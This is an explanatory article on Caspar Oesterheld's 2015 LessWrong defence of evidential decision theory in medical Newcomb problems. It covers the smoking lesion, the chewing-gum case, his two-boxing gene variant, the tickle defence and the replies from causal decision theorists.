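# Caspar Oesterheld's defence of evidential decision theory in medical Newcomb problems (2015)

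## Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the case against evidential decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. On most accounts she should maximise expected utility. For each act, she multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the largest total. The accounts differ on which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of the outcome given that she performs the act, so the best act is the one that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she considers what the act would cause and holds fixed whatever it cannot affect.

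The two rules agree on most choices, since an act is usually evidence of an outcome because it causes that outcome. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. In a medical Newcomb problem, a hidden bodily condition causes both a tempting, harmless act and a bad outcome. Philosophers have long used such cases to argue that EDT gives bad advice. In June 2015 Caspar Oesterheld, who described himself as still learning the basics of decision theory, asked on the discussion forum LessWrong why these cases count against EDT, and offered a new case. His question depends on how the medical cases compare with an older puzzle.

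### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state it with definite figures. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, who has been right about such choices 99% of the time, put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind. The predictor has since left, and nothing can change what is in the boxes. (In LessWrong versions the predictor is usually a being called Omega.)

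| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential formula is

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | a)

where a is an act, x runs over the possible outcomes, u(x) is the value of an outcome to the agent, and P(x | a) is the probability of that outcome given the act. Let each dollar be worth one unit of utility, and let the 99% hold whichever way she chooses. Then:

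- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So an evidential agent takes one box, which has a much higher expected payoff. With these sums, it would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

CDT has the same formula with a different probability in it:

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | do(a))

Here P(x | do(a)) is the probability that x would happen if the agent were to do a. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains how to compute it with the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, cuts every arrow that leads into the act, sets the act to a, and calculates the probabilities on the altered diagram. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow into the act comes from the agent's earlier state of mind, which the predictor examined. With that arrow cut,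 the choice of act does not change q, the agent's probability that box B is full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of q.

Two-boxing can also be defended without probabilities. Whether box B is full or empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. An act that does better in every state "dominates" its rival, and it seems perverse to choose the dominated one. But dominance reasoning is only safe if the states are independent of the acts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who notes that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases she would have had more fun by not studying. Her argument fails because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. The two theories differ over what kind of independence is needed. Causal theorists require causal independence,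 which holds for box B, so they accept the argument for two-boxing. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, and they reject the argument because box B has a 99% chance of being full if you take one box and a 1% chance if you take both.

Each side also has a simpler argument. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with $1,000,000 and nearly everyone who took two left with $1,000. Two-boxers reply, using the textbook's comparison, that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but not because they fly business class. They argue that the wealthy one-boxers already had a full box in front of them, so they took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000. They add that a friend who could see into box B and wanted the agent to be rich would signal the agent to take both boxes, whatever she saw.

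Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. He reported that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious but that they split about evenly on what it was, "with people thinking that the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

### The smoking lesion

Opinion on Newcomb's problem is evenly split, which makes it a poor basis for refuting EDT. Critics of EDT therefore wanted a case with the same structure but an obvious right answer. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, names the medical cases as the best-known attempt.

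The smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980), is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Tobacco companies had earlier promoted a similar theory, that a shared genetic cause lay behind both smoking and lung cancer. In the thought experiment, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot observe or control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

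The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the pleasure of smoking corresponding to the visible $1,000 and escaping cancer to the $1 million. An agent who follows causal decision theory smokes, because smoking adds $1,000 to her payoff and does not change her chance of cancer.

An evidential agent's choice depends on how strongly smoking indicates the lesion, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no figure for that. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Then 89.2% of smokers and 10.8% of non-smokers get cancer. Smoking therefore has an evidential expected utility of 109,000 and abstaining has one of 892,000, so the agent abstains.

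That is hard to defend on its face. She is certain that abstaining has no effect on her lungs. If she cares about whether she has cancer, and not about finding out that she has it, she seems to be giving up a pleasure only to avoid a piece of evidence. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, abstaining here is auspicious, meaning it is a good sign, but not efficacious.

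### The chewing-gum case

Yudkowsky replaced cigarettes and cancer with chewing gum and throat abscesses because everyone knows that smoking causes cancer, while readers have no such belief about gum and abscesses. He cites psychological research in which people given a formal argument often chose the common-sense conclusion instead of the one that followed from the argument.

In his story a first study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, and only 10% of people who do not chew it. Then a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks down the death rates:

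| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has CGTA | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks CGTA | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum lowers the risk in both rows. The researchers also find in the test tube that saliva from chewing gum kills the bacteria responsible. They hypothesize that carriers of CGTA are highly susceptible to abscesses, and that natural selection has therefore given them a taste for something that protects against abscesses. Chewers die more often because so many of them are carriers. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation in the whole population reverses within each subgroup.

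The chewing gum case is cleaner than the smoking lesion in one respect. A smoker trades a small pleasure against the bad news of a deadly disease. Chewing gum reduces the harm that the agent is worried about, so nobody can say that she abstains because she values her life more than her gum.

The two studies do not quite fit together. No mixture of 89% and 8% averages out at 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% averages out at 10%. Nothing in the argument depends on this slip, but it means that the first study cannot tell us how common the gene is among chewers, and an evidential agent needs that number. Take 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers as an illustration. Her calculation is then:

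- P(death | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809
- P(death | do not chew) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

She refuses the gum, since chewing would be news of an 81% chance of death and abstaining of a 20% chance.

A causal agent uses the same table and changes one ingredient. She weights the rows by her probability of having the gene before she considers either act, and she keeps that weight the same for both. If half the population carries CGTA, she gets:

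- Chew: 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485
- Do not chew: 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

She chews the gum, and she would also chew it if the probability that she is a carrier were something other than one half. Gum cuts the risk by 10 percentage points for carriers and by 3 for everyone else, so the expected reduction for an agent who does not know which she is lies between the two.

The disagreement is therefore entirely about whether to weight the rows by P(gene | act) or by P(gene). Yudkowsky sets out both formulas on p. 67 of his paper, the page that Oesterheld cites, although the table is on p. 3. The correlation need not be strong for an evidential agent to refuse the gum. If 10% of non-chewers carry the gene, the agent will refuse even if only 15% of chewers do. The gum's protective effect is modest and the gap between the rows is large, so a slight shift of weight from one row to the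 other outweighs it.

This reasoning applies EDT in a simple way, using population statistics as the agent's own probabilities. It ignores what she may already know about her own cravings, and the tickle defence is based on this omission.

### The charge against EDT

Anyone who favours taking one box and chewing the gum has a problem with both theories. EDT recommends taking one box but not chewing the gum, and CDT does the reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who will face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, and they judge that an agent does best on average by taking one box and smoking. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that no rational agent can consistently do both. They reasoned that in each case something the agent cannot affect has already settled whether she gets the million, so she is only choosing whether to take a sure thousand.

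The medical cases also weaken the best argument for EDT, which is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. This reply carries little weight on its own, because someone can devise a predictor to reward any rule. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a rule to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which does very well when a predictor pays only the people who follow it. But if EDT also goes wrong where no predictor is handing out rewards, the causal theorist has independent grounds for calling its success in Newcomb's problem a fluke.

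The charge was especially strong on LessWrong, where one-boxing was the popular answer. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 61.4% chose it in the forum's 2012 survey. By 2015 many of the forum's members accepted that the medical cases refute EDT in its plain form, and even *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a 2013 post in favour of evidential reasoning, conceded that it was "not a winning strategy". Many philosophers see no tension, since they would smoke and also take both boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39% of philosophers in general favour taking two boxes and 31% favour taking one, compared with 73% and 21% of decision theorists.

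Nozick had already challenged one-boxers who follow dominance reasoning in the medical cases to explain why they reject it in Newcomb's problem. He did not think their failure to do so would settle Newcomb's problem in favour of two-boxing, because two-boxers, himself included, would then have to explain why one case seems so clear and the other does not. Yudkowsky's answer was timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the abstract computation that her decision carries out. Such an agent takes one box and chews the gum.

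An evidential agent can also question the verdict that she loses in the medical cases. That verdict rests on comparing people who share the same condition, since chewers do better than non-chewers among both carriers and non-carriers. Across the whole population, however, people who don't chew the gum outlive those who do, much as one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. A one-boxer who compares outcomes across all players in Newcomb's problem needs a reason not to compare them across the whole population here.

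## The two-boxing gene and what it is meant to show

Oesterheld posted *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* on LessWrong on 29 June 2015. The post is a few paragraphs long, with three diagrams and no formulas. He framed it as a question about "why EDT is said not to work".

In Oesterheld's case, a study finds that most people who take both boxes in problems like this one have a certain gene, the "two-boxing gene", and that one-boxers lack it. Omega offers the agent the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in box A. It has looked only at her DNA, without simulating her, and has put $1,000,000 in box B if she lacks the gene and nothing if she has it. Oesterheld added in the comments that she does not know which genes she has until she chooses.

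His first causal diagram runs from the gene to the agent's choice and, by way of Omega, to the money in box B. Since Omega only translates genes into money, he leaves it out of the second diagram. The gene is then a common cause of the choice and the money, and the choice has no influence on what is in box B. The third diagram is for the chewing-gum problem, where CGTA takes the place of the two-boxing gene. He matches the cases item by item:

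| Two-boxing gene | Chewing gum | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Taking box A as well | Chewing gum | Smoking |
| The two-boxing gene | CGTA | The lesion |
| No million in box B | Throat abscess | Lung cancer |

The two-boxing gene problem differs slightly from the chewing gum problem, because gum protects against the abscess, while taking box A has no effect on box B. The smoking lesion is the closer parallel.

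Oesterheld guessed that most LessWrong readers would take one box. He thought that CDT and TDT would both recommend taking two, though he asked whether he was wrong about TDT. If he was right about the readers, they would turn down $1,000 in his case but chew the gum in Yudkowsky's, although the two cases have nearly the same diagram. He suspected that the medical cases come with an "additional, unstated intuition" that the agent learns nothing new from chewing or smoking. Perhaps she has already noticed her craving, or knowing about the study complicates matters.

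### The arithmetic

The post gives no figure for how common the gene is. Suppose that 90% of two-boxers have it and no one-boxers do. An evidential agent who applies these statistics to herself gets:

- One box: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

She takes one box. A causal agent takes both, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem.

The evidential answer does not depend on the 90%. Let p₁ be the probability that box B is full given that she takes one box, and p₂ the probability that it is full given that she takes both. Then:

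- EU(one box) = 1,000,000p₁
- EU(two boxes) = 1,000,000p₂ + 1,000

Taking one box is better whenever p₁ − p₂ > 0.001. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the general threshold as c/(a − b), where c is the sure bonus and a and b are the values of the good and bad states without it. In Oesterheld's case p₁ is 1, so one-boxing is better if more than one two-boxer in a thousand has the gene.

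The smoking lesion has the same stakes and so the same threshold. An evidential agent abstains if doing so raises her chance of escaping cancer by more than 0.001. Since the lesion changes that chance by 0.98, she will abstain even if the lesion is only about a tenth of a percentage point more likely given that she smokes. An argument that EDT recommends smoking therefore has to remove almost all of the correlation between smoking and the lesion.

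### The argument, premise by premise

The following premises and conclusion are a reconstruction of Oesterheld's defence from the post and his replies to comments. He did not set it out in this form.

1. The two-boxing gene problem and the medical cases have the same causal structure. The post states this.
2. In any such case, either what the agent knows before she acts screens off her act from the gene, or it does not. This premise is supplied, though his remark about an unstated intuition points towards it.
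3. If it does, her act is no longer bad news, and EDT smokes or chews the gum. Oesterheld says so in a comment: if you know that CGTA has no effect on how you finally resolve the problem, EDT chews too.
4. If it does not, the case is relevantly like the two-boxing gene problem. This comes from his comments on how the gene might work.
5. In the two-boxing gene problem, the agent should take one box. The post only presumes that readers will agree, and in a comment he asks why one would not "just one-box and take the money".
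6. So where the act is not screened off, she should also refuse the gum or the cigarette. This step is supplied.

The conclusion, also supplied, is that EDT gives the right advice either way and that the medical cases are not counterexamples. They seem to be counterexamples because readers assume the act gives new information when they calculate EDT's answer, but drop that assumption when they judge it.

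Screening off comes in degrees, which premise 2 leaves out. This omission is easy to fix for the smoking lesion, where the 0.001 threshold separates the cases in which an EDT agent smokes from those in which it abstains.

### The tickle defence

Premise 3 is an old idea. Suppose, in an example that Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses, that you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have checked your finger, your choice tells you nothing more about the box. In symbols, with S for the state, A for the act and T for the tickle:

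P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

Agents rarely have anything so convenient. But Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that a rational agent always has a substitute in her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which later writers call a "metatickle". He assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If so, then given her beliefs and desires, having the gene makes her no more likely to smoke. Independence is symmetric, so her smoking is also no evidence that she has the gene.

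For example, suppose that the lesion leads people to smoke only by making them crave cigarettes, and that 80% of people with the craving have the lesion. An agent who notices the craving has an 80% chance of having the lesion whether or not she smokes. Her chance of escaping cancer is then 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206. Smoking is worth 207,000 to her and abstaining 206,000, so smoking is the better choice under EDT. Smokers in general still get more cancer than non-smokers, because more of them have the craving. But that statistic doesn't apply to her, because it mixes people with and without the craving, and she knows she has it.

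In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed defends EDT against the realistic medical cases. He argues that the undesirable condition produces the tempting act only through the agent's current desires and beliefs, and that she knows these well enough that her act gives her no further evidence of the condition. He concludes that a real smoker who feels the urge to smoke has already received the bad news, so EDT and CDT do not disagree in her case.

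Eells went further than Oesterheld would want. He thought that taking both boxes was the right choice in Newcomb's problem, and he argued that EDT, properly applied, recommends it. If metatickles really are always available, EDT will also recommend taking both boxes in the gene problem, and the evidentialist will lose her best-known verdict, that one should take only one box. Oesterheld rules this out by stipulating that only the agent's final choice counts. He says in a comment that "preliminary decisions, as in Eells tickle defense paper, are also irrelevant" to whether she has the gene.

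### Whether deliberation can remove the correlation

Eells did not explain very clearly how an agent comes to know the beliefs and desires that she will act on. The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to explain this with a model of deliberation, but the result went against Eells. In Skyrms's model, the agent's probability of taking both boxes rises when two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls when one-boxing does. The gap between p₁ and p₂ shrinks as she becomes more certain of what she will do. Suppose she starts out undecided in Newcomb's problem and the gap is large. One-boxing has the higher evidential value, so she leans towards it and the gap narrows. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts have equal evidential value and she stops, almost sure that she will take one box.

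Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the gap shrinks as the agent reflects on her own attitudes, whether or not she is close to a decision, and does not widen again. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but she keeps thinking after the two acts become equally good. Once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and she ends up certain that she will take both.

Khan shows that the details of the path make no difference in Newcomb's problem, because the agent is indifferent at a fixed gap between the two probabilities, and any process that starts with a larger gap and closes it must pass through that point. The path can matter in other problems, such as *Death in Damascus*, where a person must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, knowing that Death has probably predicted where she will be. With Khan's payoffs, she is indifferent when the two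 conditional probabilities of Death being in Aleppo add up to 0.9. If they converge on their average, their sum never changes, so her starting beliefs decide whether she ends up staying or fleeing. She reaches the same answer as a deliberating causal agent only under rather special assumptions. So even with Huttegger's improvements, the tickle defence does not make EDT agree with CDT in every problem.

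Another difficulty is that people do not always do what they choose to do. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that self-knowledge might screen off the agent's choice while her slips are still evidence. Suppose the smoker from before, who has an 80% chance of having the lesion, is equally likely to choose either act, and her choice gives her no evidence about the lesion. Suppose also that people with the lesion who choose to abstain end up smoking anyway 2% of the time, and nobody else slips. Then 80.3% of those who smoke have the lesion, compared with 79.7% of those who abstain. This difference is tiny, but it is about six times what EDT needs to recommend abstaining.

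Armendt reports a reply from Eells and Elliott Sober, who argue that an agent should treat the direction of her slips as random, and that the less she can do so, the less appropriate it is to apply standards of rational choice to her. *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, by Eells and Sober, accordingly presents the assumptions behind their defence as assumptions about rational deliberation. Armendt answers that an agent can tend to slip more in one direction than the other without either act being inevitable, and that such an agent still needs advice. In the example above, the agent carries out her choice at least 98% of the time, so it would be strange to say that decision theory does not apply to her.

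### When the gene affects the reasoning itself

Huttegger restricts his result to agents who act with "integrity", meaning that their choice depends only on their probabilities, their values and the decision rule they accept. If some hidden factor also influences the choice, introspection may not remove all of the correlation, and EDT may still recommend taking one box.

Oesterheld's gene is a hidden factor of this kind. He calls its workings "mysterious" and suggests that it might make people certain that they have the gene or certain that they don't, affect how they interpret studies of the genetic Newcomb problem, or make them comfortable with "decision theories whose names start with 'C'". The agent knows only that it usually leads people to take both boxes in the end. If she is persuaded by the causal argument for two-boxing, the gene could be the cause. Eells had excluded this possibility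 by assuming, as Khan notes, that the agent believes the common cause has no significant influence on which act she judges correct in light of her beliefs and desires.

Readers naturally make the same assumption about CGTA. They imagine that it produces a craving for gum, which someone who has read the studies could easily override, and that it could not affect her views on decision theory. Oesterheld argues that Yudkowsky's description of the problem does not include this assumption. A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, another LessWrong post, likewise questioned whether the smoking lesion is a valid counterexample to EDT.

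This second half of the argument is needed because the tickle defence does not cover everyone. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Huttegger quotes, accepted that it works for fully rational agents with complete self-knowledge. But he replied that decision theory should also advise people who cannot tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. Eells has little to offer such people. Oesterheld can say that they are in the same position as someone facing the two-boxing gene and should abstain. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* had similarly argued that the tickle defence does not apply to the standard medical case.

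### Is the intuition borrowed from Newcomb's problem?

The whole argument now depends on premise 5, that one should take one box when Omega has only looked for a gene. Oesterheld gives little support for this premise beyond his guess about what readers would do, and several people who replied said they would take both boxes.

The intuition to one-box may well carry over from the original problem. Oesterheld kept Omega, the boxes and the prizes, and his audience was used to answering "one box" whenever those appeared. But many of them gave that answer because Omega had simulated them, so their decision and Omega's prediction reflected the same computation. Oesterheld removed the simulation, and his own guess that TDT would take both boxes suggests that this reason no longer applies.

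One way to test this is to remove Omega, as in Oesterheld's second diagram. Suppose a trust fund pays $1,000,000 at the age of 40 to everyone born without a certain gene. Today someone offers you $1,000, and you know that most people who accept such offers have the gene, while nobody who declines them does. The probabilities and payoffs are the same as before. Turning down the $1,000 now seems much less attractive, and much more like refusing a cigarette to avoid learning that you have the lesion. Someone who would take one box from Omega but accept this offer is responding to the story rather than its causal structure.

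Some have also argued that the two kinds of case differ. A commenter on *The Smoking Lesion*, an earlier LessWrong post, observed that Newcomb's predictor detects and responds to the disposition to take both boxes, while a disposition to smoke is harmless and merely shares a cause with cancer. By that standard, the two-boxing gene is like the lesion, since Omega pays according to the gene and would pay the same if the gene had no effect on anyone's choices. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) makes a different distinction. It compares genetically influenced choices to a game in which the predictor interferes with the agent to make her choose as predicted, and concludes that properly qualified causal and evidential theories agree about them. That would also clear EDT of the charge, but without appealing to one-boxing.

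Even if the cases are exactly alike, it does not follow that one should refuse the gum. The same commenter said that if the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem really were alike, he would be more confident in two-boxing, because the right answer is more obvious in the smoking lesion. Oesterheld uses the judgement about boxes to revise the one about gum, but a causal theorist can reason in the opposite direction.

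An evidentialist can still support premise 5 by pointing to the payoffs, since in the example above, one-boxers average $1,000,000 and two-boxers $101,000. But the same reasoning leads her to refuse the gum, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects it there. A reader who would take both boxes can accept the tickle defence and still think that EDT gives bad advice whenever a gene influences the choice in ways the agent cannot detect.

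## Replies from the causal side

Oesterheld's post drew 93 comments, many from people who would take both boxes if Omega had only read their DNA. Several of them would still take one box in Newcomb's original problem. They agree with CDT about the gene case but don't accept the theory, so they need a reason for taking both boxes there that doesn't apply equally to the original problem.

### Revealing the gene without changing it

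One commenter in the thread under *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* objected that "your decision merely reveals what genes you have". On this view, the dominance argument applies because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the agent carries the gene. Oesterheld told another two-boxer that two-boxing "will not give you the $1M". The reply was that one-boxing would not help a carrier either.

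The commenter Unknowns added that the choice in Newcomb's original problem also only reveals what is in the box, which is a good answer to someone who one-boxes there. The objector first responded that in the original problem the choice causes the box's contents, with causation running backwards. After another commenter quoted Nozick's 1969 article, which does not imply backward causation, the objector retreated to the weaker claim that Omega's prediction, unlike a gene test, takes the agent's decision into account. That claim relies on logical dependence between the decision and the prediction, which is the basis of timeless and functional decision theory.

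A consistent two-boxer can accept what Unknowns says about the original problem and still answer Oesterheld. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In his example, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer only because of his eye color, and taking one box costs him $1,000 a month. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. On his account, one-boxers are richer because people with that property usually face a full box. Oesterheld's Omega works the same way but uses DNA instead of a brain scan.

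The comparison with Blue is inexact because Blue knows his eye colour, whereas Oesterheld's agent does not know which gene she has. Blue's choice therefore tells him nothing new, and Wells notes that EDT would take both boxes in his position. An evidentialist can also object that Wells counts as "circumstance" whatever the agent cannot causally affect, which assumes the causal view of what she should hold fixed. But both sides expect one-boxers to end up richer, and Wells attributes this to their circumstances rather than their choices. The fact that two-boxers miss out on the million is therefore not enough to show that two-boxing is a mistake.

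### Whether a gene leaves room for choice

Another commenter compared the two-boxing gene to the photic sneeze reflex, an inherited tendency to sneeze in bright light. In this version, Omega pays $1,000,000 to anyone with the gene for the reflex and, separately, $1,000 to anyone who looks at a bright light without sneezing. The commenter argued that you should hold back the sneeze if you can, but that there is no point in asking what you should do if the gene makes you sneeze. Others made the same complaint about Oesterheld's case, saying that if a gene determines what I do, I am not making a decision.

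Unknowns replied that one could say the same of a brain. Suppose the players are deterministic programs that understand the game but cannot read their own source code. Omega reads each program's code and puts in the million if the program will take one box. Programs that do so get the million, even though their code determined their choice. A chess program is just as deterministic, and it would play badly if it stopped looking ahead because its move was already determined.

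This is a good answer to the worry about choice. But Unknowns also concluded that the genetic problem and the original are identical for decision theory, and that does not follow. A critic suggested a different set of programs, each containing a variable called TMP3. Programs in which TMP3 is true tend to take one box, and Omega looks only at TMP3. A program that discovered its own TMP3 value could take both boxes, whatever the value was, without affecting the money. Unknowns objected that Oesterheld's agent is not allowed to know her gene. The critic admitted being less sure about a program that does not know its value, and even being tempted to take one box in that case.

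The TMP3 example is closer to Oesterheld's post, which says only that *most* two-boxers have the gene. Omega can work out what a program will do from its full code, but a single variable provides only evidence of what it will do. Another two-boxer conceded that if the correlation were perfect, "gene" would just be a name for the brain state that produces the decision, and the right choices would be to take one box and not to smoke. The two problems are equivalent if the gene captures the agent's whole reasoning, but Oesterheld's description does not require this.

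### Whether the statistics apply to someone who reasons

The same commenter, a two-boxer, expected the correlation between gene and choice to be weaker among people who think carefully about the problem. Oesterheld asked whether, if 99.9% of two-boxers had the gene, the commenter would assume they were in the other 0.1%. The commenter replied that the post gave no figures and that something like 70% had seemed reasonable. At 70%, they would put their own chance of being an exception above 30%. They said that 99.9% would be strong evidence that genes affect thinking far more than they had believed, and might make this a real Newcomb problem.

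EDT does not need a figure anywhere near 99.9% to recommend one-boxing. If 70% of two-boxers and no one-boxers have the gene, the probability of a full box is 0.7 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. EDT recommends two-boxing only if that difference falls below 0.001. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the study applies to her, and that otherwise her choice is no evidence about her genes. The difference is then 0.007, and one-boxing is still better by an expected $6,000. EDT would recommend two-boxing only if she thought the chance was below about one in 700.

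A more careful version of the objection concerns the decision-maker's reference class, which might be all one-boxers or only reluctant ones persuaded by EDT. One commenter argued that if the people in the study were bad at decision theory or had not seen the data, their choices were little evidence about someone who had seen it. Oesterheld answered that the correlation is meant to hold for people in the decision-maker's position too. The researchers could have told their subjects, falsely, that an earlier study had found the correlation. This makes the case consistent, but it makes the study very different from any that a real smoker is likely to read about.

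Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out when a predictor's general success rate applies to a particular person. In one of his models, the predictor is right 70% of the time, and the agent knows that she belongs to a 20% minority that the predictor ignores. If she has no idea how that minority tends to choose, she should still give the predictor a 56% chance of being right about her, and EDT recommends one-boxing whenever that chance is above 50.05%. If the predictor sorts people by something they do not know about themselves, such as a gene variant, the full 70% applies to her as long as she has no other relevant information. Strong beliefs about how people like her choose can push the figure below 50%, but simply feeling unusual is not enough.

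Oesterheld returned to this issue in a 2017 post, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, where he wondered whether causal theorists are trying to make better predictions than their own conditional probabilities provide. If an agent has reason to think she is an exception, her probabilities should already reflect it, and EDT will use the corrected numbers. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but accept that this way of thinking has some appeal, because it seems natural to work out how well an act would turn out by considering only the worlds in which one performs it.

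The question is a fair challenge to the commenter who hoped to be an exception, but a committed causal theorist does not predict that she will be one. She can agree that box B will probably be empty if she takes both boxes, and still take both, because leaving the $1,000 behind would not put money in box B.

### What a causal diagram adds

A commenter with a background in decision analysis thought that EDT goes wrong earlier, when the agent turns the story into a model. EDT uses a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of gene, choice and money. CDT uses a causal model, which also includes what influences what. The commenter compared the joint distribution to a map, which is still accurate when turned upside down, and the causal model to gravity, which you cannot reverse without changing the world.

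An evidentialist can accept that causal models contain more information and still ask why that information should change her choice. One answer is that it affects which probabilities she should use. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* discusses a proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour that everyone should use the evidential formula. They think EDT and CDT disagree about whether the agent's act is an intervention, that is, whether something independent of its usual causes brings it about. If experimenters pay people to take a health supplement, for example, taking it is no longer a sign that someone cares about her health. Likewise, an agent who regards her choice of boxes as an intervention will see no connection between that choice and her genes, so even EDT will recommend taking both boxes. But in Oesterheld's case the gene influences the final choice however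 the agent deliberates, so she has no obvious justification for regarding that choice as an intervention.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses causal models to define when one decision theory outperforms another. He compares the average payoffs that would result if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given theory, for instance through education. CDT does at least as well as EDT if the agents' beliefs are correct and their theory affects their payoffs only through their acts.

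In Newcomb's problem the theory can also affect the payoff in another way, because the predictor may detect which theory the agent follows. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that Omega predicts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Then CDT does better on this measure if

Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

This threshold equals the evidential one, but it applies to a causal effect rather than a correlation. Teaching people decision theory does not change their DNA, so Δ is zero in Oesterheld's case. If a share g of the population has the gene, the average payout is $1,000,000 × (1 − g) when everyone one-boxes and $1,000 more when everyone two-boxes.

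An evidentialist can object that this test is already a causal one. Making everyone follow one theory makes them all act alike, which removes the correlation an individual relies on when she chooses. But the test favours EDT over CDT if the predictor responds strongly enough to the agent's theory, so by Sjölander's standard someone can consistently favour one-boxing in the original problem and two-boxing in the genetic one.

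### A lesion that affects the decision rule

Neal considers a smoking lesion that works much like Oesterheld's gene. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but does not cause it. People with the lesion tend to follow a rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT, while the others tend to follow a rule that recommends abstaining. Since everyone wants to smoke, the desire is not evidence of the lesion. The tickle defence therefore does not help, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

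Ahmed had called this kind of case absurd, because a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. Eells assumed that rational people all use the correct rule, but Neal points out that careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, which means many of them must be making a lasting mistake. This supports Oesterheld's view that a hidden cause could influence the reasoning itself.

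Neal would smoke. He asks us to imagine noticing that people whose decisions seem rational to us get cancer more often than people whose decisions seem irrational, perhaps because a gene affects both decision-making and cancer risk. He doubts that anyone would try to avoid cancer by making decisions they considered irrational. He presents this as an intuition that a defender of EDT might not share.

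His next case has a predictor who makes the same prediction for everyone. The participants know that either 80% or 20% of their population would take one box, but not which. If one-boxers are the majority, everyone's opaque box contains $1,000,000. Otherwise, everyone's is empty. A participant who thinks of herself as typical, and initially finds the two possibilities equally likely, should be 80% confident that the opaque box is full if she takes one box and 20% confident if she takes both. Under EDT, she should therefore take one. Yet whichever group is the majority, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the evidentialist cannot defend one-boxing in this case by arguing that one-boxers end up richer.

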